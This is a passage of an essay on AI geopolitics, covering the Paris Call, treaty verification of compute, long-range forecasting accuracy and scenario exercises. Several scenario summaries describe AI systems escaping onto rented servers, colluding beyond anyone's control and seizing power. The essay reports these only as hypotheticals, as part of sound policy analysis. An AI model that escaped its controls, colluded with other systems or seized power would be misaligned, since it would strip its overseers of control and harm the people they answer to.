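Other governments have tried to write rules that the United States and China might later adopt. On November 9 France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

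The French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said nothing in it was wrong, but it would not work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

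The Paris Call could still be useful to a later treaty, because governments can't agree on a limit until they agree on how to measure what they are limiting. Its signatories plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make different companies' models easier to compare.

Britain hopes to bring in the absent powers through the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the Paris meeting remotely and was already planning to put AI high on the G20's agenda. On November 30 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A week earlier the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked governments to develop a global framework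 within a year, backed by independent oversight.

The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact. China might find it easier to sign, because Xi already uses nearly the same words about human control. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. A compact weak enough for Washington to accept would probably resemble the Paris Call. The independent oversight Guterres wants is the part most likely to be dropped.

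### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. From the early 1960s, American leaders could wait because their submarines and buried missiles would survive a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach to AGI.

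They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change, without trying to win that race or slow AI down. An opponent would then gain little by attacking, and American leaders could learn that a rival had pulled ahead without feeling they had to act at once.

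Mazarr's own proposal is similar, but the two governments would also formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI and prepare their societies for accidents and criminal attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that such preparations also help a country compete. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complicated systems will sometimes fail whatever their operators do, and concludes that a country that recovers well from accidents can gain more from AI than one that does not.

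This approach is attractive mainly because a government can begin by itself, and better cyber defences for hospitals are useful whichever forecast comes true. But protection can frighten a rival, which is the security dilemma again. If American data centres were immune to sabotage and American defences could stop Chinese missiles, Chinese leaders might think the United States was preparing to seek dominance. Washington and Moscow had similar worries during the Cold War, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

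Riding out the transition also works only if the advantage of being first is modest or temporary. If automated research made one country's lead grow every month, its rival could defend itself well for a year and still lose. Frelinger and Mueller's plan is designed for the United States, and a country without a leading AI industry would find it much harder to counter AI-enabled weapons.

### What inspectors could and could not see

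A treaty would have to set limits that each side could check. Hardware is the easiest to check, partly because large data centres use a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would use about 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 average American homes.

Inspectors would find it much harder to check what runs on the chips. People can carry algorithms in their heads, and a company can keep a finished model on its own servers without telling anyone. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, mentions Chinese engineers who took hard drives of software and training data through Southeast Asian airports to use data centres abroad. It also suggests that those data centres may have let American officials see some of the Chinese work. If so, the November licensing rules could slow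 China's progress and also make it harder to observe.

Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on chips over time. Suppose a treaty allowed no training cluster larger than 100,000 H100s, and the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, close to the rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models. To hold capability at the original level, the limit would have to fall to about 3,700 chips after three years. That many chips would use about five megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could hide.

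The two sides would also have to agree on a starting count of chips. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China differ by enough to fill 13 clusters of the permitted size.

How good the inspections have to be depends on what a cheater could gain. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* analyses the race as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose that holding back together is worth 3 to each country and racing together is worth 1. A country that races while the other holds back gets *W*, which is more than 3. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country joins the race and both get 1. With *d* as the chance of catching the cheat, cheating is worth:

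(1 − *d*) × *W* + *d* × 1

The expected reward for cheating is less than 3, the reward for keeping the agreement, only if *d*, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, is greater than (*W* − 3) / (*W* − 1), where *W* is the reward for winning alone. If winning alone is worth 5, inspectors need to catch cheats more than 50 percent of the time. If it is worth 21, they need to catch them more than 90 percent of the time, and if it is worth 101, more than 98 percent. Governments that expect a rival to catch up within months could therefore manage with ordinary inspections. Governments that believe in a decisive advantage need nearly perfect ones, even though they have the most to fear from a race.

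Past treaties show the same difference between things that are easy and hard to count. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles let inspectors live beside a missile plant in each country for years. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

Transparency about research would help, but the leader would lose part of its lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a July proposal for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and let one another see their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, said companies should disclose everything except their model weights. Chinese companies would then learn American methods for free, which is Trump's objection to this openness. Hendrycks and colleagues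 suggest using AI systems as inspectors that would read a company's code and report only whether it had followed the rules. Both governments would first have to trust the inspecting model, which one of them or its companies would probably have built.

Making a country's AI harder to attack can also make it harder to inspect. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which inspectors would need to find. A Cold War method could partly resolve this conflict. Missile submarines hid at sea, but satellites could count them during construction, and the 1972 agreements forbade interference with those satellites. Governments could similarly count chips as they left the factory and let the data centres' defences stay secret. Most of the counting would have to take place in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own territory.

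### What a pact would do to everyone else

The closest precedent for a two-power agreement on a dangerous technology is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which American and Soviet diplomats largely wrote together. It recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and required the other members to promise never to get one. In return they received help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith to disarm. India refused to sign because it thought the treaty discriminated. Nearly every other country eventually joined, partly because a world with dozens of nuclear powers seemed worse than an unequal treaty.

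An AI treaty on the same model would probably restrict countries in more areas. Japan can collect taxes and run hospitals without nuclear weapons, but a country barred from frontier AI might do both less well and have weaker cyber defences. If a treaty froze current national shares of AI compute, all countries other than the United States and China would together have about 18 percent. A system for tracking chips would also let the two governments decide together who received them. A country that Washington refuses can now turn to Huawei, but a pact could remove that option.

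Middle powers would have some influence over such a treaty. A reliable count of chips would require the cooperation of TSMC and of Dutch and South Korean suppliers, so their governments could ask for guaranteed access in exchange. They would need to ask early, because the two leaders could build their own supply chains if the treaty lasted long enough. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI's rapid advance will frustrate ambitions for autonomy in any case. A treaty that prevented a war over Taiwan might still be a good bargain for Japan or South Korea, even if it made their dependence permanent.

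Even under a treaty, AI could change relations between governments and their own people. Kulveit and colleagues gave rivalry, lower costs and tighter control as reasons for states to replace people with AI, and an agreement would remove only the rivalry. A requirement to keep AI "always under human control" doesn't specify how many humans must share that control. A government in which a dozen officials directed an automated army, police force and tax office would meet it.

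## How far ahead can the fate of states be forecast?

A treaty between Washington and Beijing could shape other states for decades, but it is unclear whether anyone can forecast the fate of states that far ahead. In the 1990s, several well-known writers predicted that the state would decline. They wrote while relations among the great powers were unusually quiet, so their mistakes may show how much renewed rivalry can upset a forecast.

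Scoring old forecasts is difficult because many are vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives some examples precise enough to check, such as a 1980 projection that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the projection was about 3 percent too high. Nobody can calculate such an error for the claim that the state is in retreat, so any score for the 1990s writers depends partly on judgement.

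### Four predictions of decline

Kenichi Ohmae, a Japanese management consultant, argued in *The End of the Nation State* (1995) that countries no longer made sense as economic units because investment, industry, information and consumers crossed borders easily. He expected "region states" of perhaps 5 to 20 million people, such as Hong Kong and the neighbouring part of southern China, to become the natural units instead. That region prospered, and by 2018 the economy of Shenzhen, just across the border, was larger than Hong Kong's. But Beijing kept control of both cities and imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. Governments almost everywhere also closed their borders that spring because of the pandemic.

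The British political economist Susan Strange thought authority was passing from governments to markets, multinational companies, accounting firms and criminal organisations. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), she expected governments to interfere more in daily life while controlling important outcomes less. Financial markets can still overrule a government. When Britain's prime minister Liz Truss announced large unfunded tax cuts in September 2022, investors sold British government bonds, and she resigned within a month. But governments rescued the banks in 2008, and Arthur Andersen, one of the giant accounting firms of the 1990s, collapsed in 2002 after American prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice.

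*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the American investor James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, predicted that computers would let people keep their wealth where no army or tax office could reach it. The rich would move into digital money and choose whichever government offered the best terms. Tax revenue and welfare states would collapse, and large countries would break up. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and several countries now compete for wealthy residents. Yet tax revenue in rich countries has reached a record share of national income. Digital money has also proved easier to trace than the book predicted. In 2021 the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin that an American pipeline company had paid to hackers.

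Martin van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, argued in *The Rise and Decline of the State* (1999) that states had grown by preparing to fight one another. He thought they were losing their main purpose because nuclear weapons had made such wars too dangerous for the strongest states. He also expected welfare states to retreat and armed groups to do more of the world's fighting. Two years later al-Qaeda attacked the United States, and in 2021 the Taliban retook Afghanistan after a twenty-year war against America and its allies. But the Taliban governed Afghanistan as a state, and in 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine began the largest war between states in Europe since 1945.

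| Forecast | What came true | What did not | Main causes of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohmae: regions replace countries as economic units | Some cross-border regions grew rich | Governments kept control of them and of their borders | Domestic politics and the pandemic, later rivalry |
| Strange: authority passes to markets and companies | Markets can still overrule governments | Governments rescued the banks and took control of sensitive trade | The 2008 crisis, later rivalry |
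| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: digital money destroys the tax base | Digital money, competition for the rich | Tax revenue rose | Cooperation between tax offices |
| Van Creveld: states lose their purpose as major war ends | Armed groups defeated or exhausted strong states | Large wars between states returned and welfare spending held up | Rivalry for war, voters for welfare |

### How much of the error came from rivalry

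The timing suggests that rivalry did not cause the largest forecasting errors. Public spending in rich countries has barely moved as a share of GDP since 1980, so the prediction that governments would shrink was already failing when relations among the great powers were most peaceful.

Tax offices regained some control by cooperating. In 2010 Congress passed a law that made foreign banks report accounts held by Americans, and more than 100 governments, including China and Russia, later agreed to exchange such information automatically. They probably did so more because they were short of money after the financial crisis than because of rivalry. Western governments expanded surveillance after 2001 mainly because of terrorism, not competition with another great power.

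Rivalry explains more of the errors in the predictions about trade, technology and war. Ohmae's borderless economy did not allow for an American ban on selling advanced chips to China, or for governments paying companies to build chip factories at home. Rivalry most directly undermined Van Creveld's forecast, which rested on the claim that strong states would stop preparing to fight one another. That claim has partly held up, though. The strongest nuclear powers have supplied each other's enemies but avoided open war with each other, although India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, fought in 1999 and exchanged missile strikes in 2025.

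Some people did expect rivalry to return. Kenneth Waltz, whose theory of imitation among states came up earlier, argued in 1993 that other great powers would soon rise to balance the United States. He was right about China, but he also expected Japan and Germany to become great powers, probably with nuclear weapons of their own. His theory was better at predicting that new great powers would rise than at predicting which countries they would be. That is a serious limitation for anyone asking whether a particular state will stay independent. Japan, for example, would have a very different future as a third great power than as a middle power under American protection.

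### What experts could see 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, is known for finding that experts struggle to beat informed outsiders when they predict political events up to five years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) extended that work to 25 years, using questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and that nobody could fully score until 2022.

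Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability, in steps of ten percentage points, that certain events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years they judged whether each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power. India, Pakistan and North Korea did, and because some candidates appeared in both years, these three account for five of the 42 cases over 25 years. In 1997 the forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Borders changed in nine of those cases, including the division of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian land.

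To measure accuracy, Tetlock and colleagues squared the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table combines all three horizons. Its last two columns show how often events failed to happen when forecasters gave them more than a 50 percent chance, and how often they happened when forecasters gave them less.

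| Question and forecasters | Average error | "Likely" events that did not happen | "Unlikely" events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.034 | 23% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 45% | 4% |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | 24% | 9% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 27% | 10% |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly beat the others, who were mostly well-informed generalists. They also beat a formula that was given the number of countries that would get the bomb but not which ones. Experts on borders did no better than the others. Both groups still beat the equivalent formula for borders, so their forecasts had some value, but as they forecast further ahead, their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as those for nuclear weapons.

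A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, scored forecasters differently, by roughly the chance that they gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on forecasts of nuclear weapons over 25 years. The score for borders was only 0.86 even at five years, so it was easier to forecast which countries would have nuclear weapons in 25 years than which countries' borders would change within five.

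Nuclear programmes are easier to forecast than border changes, probably because they take years of work that specialists can recognise, such as building reactors and enriching uranium. Borders depend more on what a few leaders decide in a crisis. If the same holds for AI, experts should be fairly good at predicting which countries will have large data centres in ten years, but much worse at predicting whether Washington will cut off an ally or Beijing will blockade Taiwan. Those decisions matter more to the independence of middle powers than data centres do. This supports the claim that rivalry makes their future hard to predict, though only by analogy.

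Forecasters also miscalculated how risk accumulates over long periods. If a country has a 10 percent chance of losing territory in any five years, and that risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 41 percent. Most forecasters who put the five-year risk at 10 percent or more gave figures for longer periods that were lower than this calculation implies. A government that reasons in the same way will worry too little about a small yearly risk to its independence.

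The study is weak evidence on some points because it had only nine border experts and gave forecasters about a minute for each country. Forecasters could not choose a probability between 0 and 10 percent, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about slow changes in a fairly calm period, which they say made success easier.

In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the others put it at 18 percent. The experts scored better because no such war happened, but a war would have reversed the result. Tetlock and colleagues warn that experts will score worse whenever a disaster occurs that they dismissed more readily than other people did. Tetlock also asked in 1997 whether world politics was leaving the old contest for power behind, and people who thought the contest would continue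 gave lower odds of nuclear war.

### Warning of a crisis two years ahead

Statistical models can identify countries in danger of political collapse, but over a much shorter period. In 1994 the US government set up what later became the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whose work the CIA funded. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone, Robert Bates and their colleagues, describes the task force's best-known model. The model covers civil wars, mass killings and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority from 1955 to 2003. It distinguished countries that would have such a crisis from those that wouldn't with more than 80 percent accuracy, two years in advance.

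The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality rate, whether it discriminates against a minority and whether several of its neighbours are at war. Type of government matters most. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions are in much more danger than full democracies or strict dictatorships.

The accuracy is less impressive for a government that wants to know where the next crisis will be, because crises are rare. Suppose four of 160 countries will have a crisis. A model that classifies 80 percent of each group correctly identifies about three of the four, but also raises false alarms about 31 of the 156 stable countries, so only about one warning in eleven is correct. The warnings are still useful to an aid agency, since the risk in a flagged country is almost four times the average.

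The model covers collapses like Somalia's, but it cannot be used to forecast which states will lose their independence to a stronger power, as Poland did when it was divided and Czechoslovakia did under Soviet control. It also does not measure technology. Its four facts predicted crises when governments depended on soldiers and taxpayers, and there is no way to know in advance whether they would work as well if AI did those jobs.

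### Three sets of AI futures

Researchers who think the past is a poor guide to advanced AI often write scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures, not necessarily the most likely ones. Three recent sets of scenarios cover AI and world politics.

In a 2025 RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues described eight futures after interviewing 26 people. The futures differ in whether one actor or many develop AGI and in who gains from it. In either case, AGI could strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or its development could stop. They chose the futures based on how large the effects would be rather than how likely they were.

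Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published another set of scenarios in Foreign Affairs. Their *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or several control it.

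| Exercise | What it varies | Futures | Where the state itself changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Number of developers; who gains power | 8 | The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup; partly Authoritarian Advantage |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence; ease of copying; whether China races | 8 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress; concentration of control | 5, with 10 endings | Take-off; partly Big AI |

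None of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions is about the state itself. Their eight worlds are meant to help Washington choose a strategy, and in all of them the American government is still there to carry it out. In some, terrorists and rogue states may get superintelligence, but Sullivan and Feldman treat this as a danger for governments to manage and do not ask whether it could leave a government unable to govern.

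In The Wild Frontier, Pavel and colleagues imagine that AGI becomes cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political extremists until states no longer have the resources to respond. In The AGI Coup, AI systems that nobody controls cooperate and become the dominant power. In Authoritarian Advantage, the Chinese state stays in charge, but its relationship with its people changes because AI lets the government suppress dissent very accurately and replace low-skilled workers with robots.

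Of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, Take-off imagines the most change. By 2030 AI runs whole organisations and people mostly approve its recommendations. In one ending AI helps countries coordinate so closely that something like a world government emerges, and in the other AI seizes power. In one ending of another scenario, Big AI, a few American companies threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its laws, at a time when European businesses have no good alternative to them.

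None of the three explores in much depth the forecast that only one or two states will stay independent. Pavel and colleagues mention a future in which the United States and its adversaries all gain at the expense of everyone else, but they fold it into their other categories because one side usually gains more. Which side gains more might matter little to Japan or Brazil. The Carnegie Endowment's matrix for middle powers is more useful on this question.

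### How the scenarios compare with events

The Centre for Future Generations put dates on its scenarios, so their first year and a half can be checked. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress has stalled by late 2026 and investors have lost interest in larger models, neither of which happened. In the Big AI scenario, Chinese companies trail by more than a year in early 2027, about twice the lag in most measurements this autumn.

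Other steps came true early or in a different form. In Diplomacy, US government testers ask a company to delay a powerful model around New Year 2027, and the two presidents get a hotline for AI emergencies after an AI system escapes onto rented servers. In reality, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel that September. In Arms race, an American model's skill at finding software flaws leads the president to start a secret joint project with the three leading labs in 2026. Models found serious weaknesses in encryption that year, but the NSA only asked for a small team to take over that research, and no joint project is publicly known. Events in 2026 therefore combined parts of several separate scenarios.

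An earlier RAND exercise shows how a scenario can be more useful than a forecast from the same study. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023) reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. But in one of its four scenarios, Chinese Surprise, three Chinese organisations announced such an advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

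The scenario was wrong in most of its details. It involved Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute, with state funding, whereas a hedge fund financed DeepSeek. It also had China overtaking its competitors, which DeepSeek did not do. Yet a reader who had taken the scenario seriously would have been less surprised by DeepSeek than one who relied on the consensus.

### Where scenarios help and where they mislead

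A forecast's probability is useful only if the forecaster has some basis for it, but a scenario lets a government prepare for an event whose probability nobody knows. Pavel and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that planners tend to treat an unfamiliar event as improbable and then stop thinking about it. RAND also runs exercises in which people have to react to such an event. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions where someone playing the national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis.

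Scenarios can also reveal that two people who disagree about policy disagree about the future. Sullivan and Feldman point out that people who want to spend heavily on the best models usually assume rivals will find them hard to copy, while people who want to sell American AI abroad often assume copying will be easy. They advise officials to choose the scenario they think most likely, test each policy in it, and check which policies would do serious harm in the others.

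The detail that makes a scenario useful can also make it seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be likelier than the break alone, but the forecasters gave the combination more than three times the probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing.

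The Centre for Future Generations' *Arms race* describes a war in which China steals an American model, the United States sabotages a Chinese data centre, Washington rejects a pause and Chinese troops land in Taiwan. Each event makes the next easier to believe. But if a story has eight steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 17 percent chance of coming true.

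Agreement between exercises is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who write them consult one another. Jeff Alstott of RAND advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Pavel and colleagues thank him for supporting their report. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, also advised the Centre, and Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an example of a detailed scenario. They acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose blind spots may have influenced the report's choice of futures. Experts on pensions or African states might have raised different concerns.

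Shared assumptions can also change quickly. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI had no obvious inputs that governments could control, because computing power was widely available. By 2025 they treated chip controls as one of the main ways Washington could influence who develops AGI.

### Signs that would favour one forecast

Tetlock and colleagues propose that people with opposing theories agree in advance on which events would count against each theory, and by how much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that only one or two states will stay independent, and that a lead growing for three years running would be four times as likely in that case as otherwise. If they then see such a lead, they should raise their estimate to 50 percent. Writing the numbers down first makes it harder to explain the result away.

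The best signs are events that one forecast leads us to expect and the others do not.

| Forecast | Sign in its favour | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States grow stronger | Governments under threat use AI to collect more tax and enforce more law, and own a growing share of compute | Private companies own most compute, and the American tax agency has lost many of its staff |
| States need their citizens less | Wage taxes fall as a share of revenue, and spending on schools and health falls with them | Income tax revenue was still rising in most rich countries in 2024 |
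| Companies and armed groups take power | A company defies a great power's order and the government gives in, or a group without a foreign sponsor uses AI-guided drones to govern territory | Anthropic obeyed the June order the same night |
| Only one or two states stay independent | The leader's advantage, in months, grows year after year, and a middle power reverses a vital decision to keep its AI | The American lead has widened and narrowed since 2023, and no such reversal is publicly known |
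| States adapt | Countries lose an AI supplier and switch to another without serious disruption, and voters can still remove their governments | The June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, too short to be a real test |

Some of these signs are useful only in pairs. As Norway's oil wealth shows, a fall in wage taxes would mean little unless public services also got worse. A growing American lead would matter less if other countries could still buy what they needed on good terms.

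Other indicators that attract attention would not help much in telling the forecasts apart. The number of UN members would probably stay the same whether states adapted or became dependent on Washington. High public spending would fit both stronger states and states that live off the profits of AI companies while their citizens lose influence. A summit promise to keep AI under human control would fit all five forecasts until someone had to give up something important to honor it.

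The signs also differ in how much warning they give. Tax revenue changes slowly enough that governments would have time to respond to a gradual loss of dependence on their citizens, even though statisticians publish the figures a year or more late. A great power, however, could cut off an ally's AI overnight. A government that waited for a clear example of this would learn which forecast was right only after some country, perhaps its own, had lost access to systems it needed.
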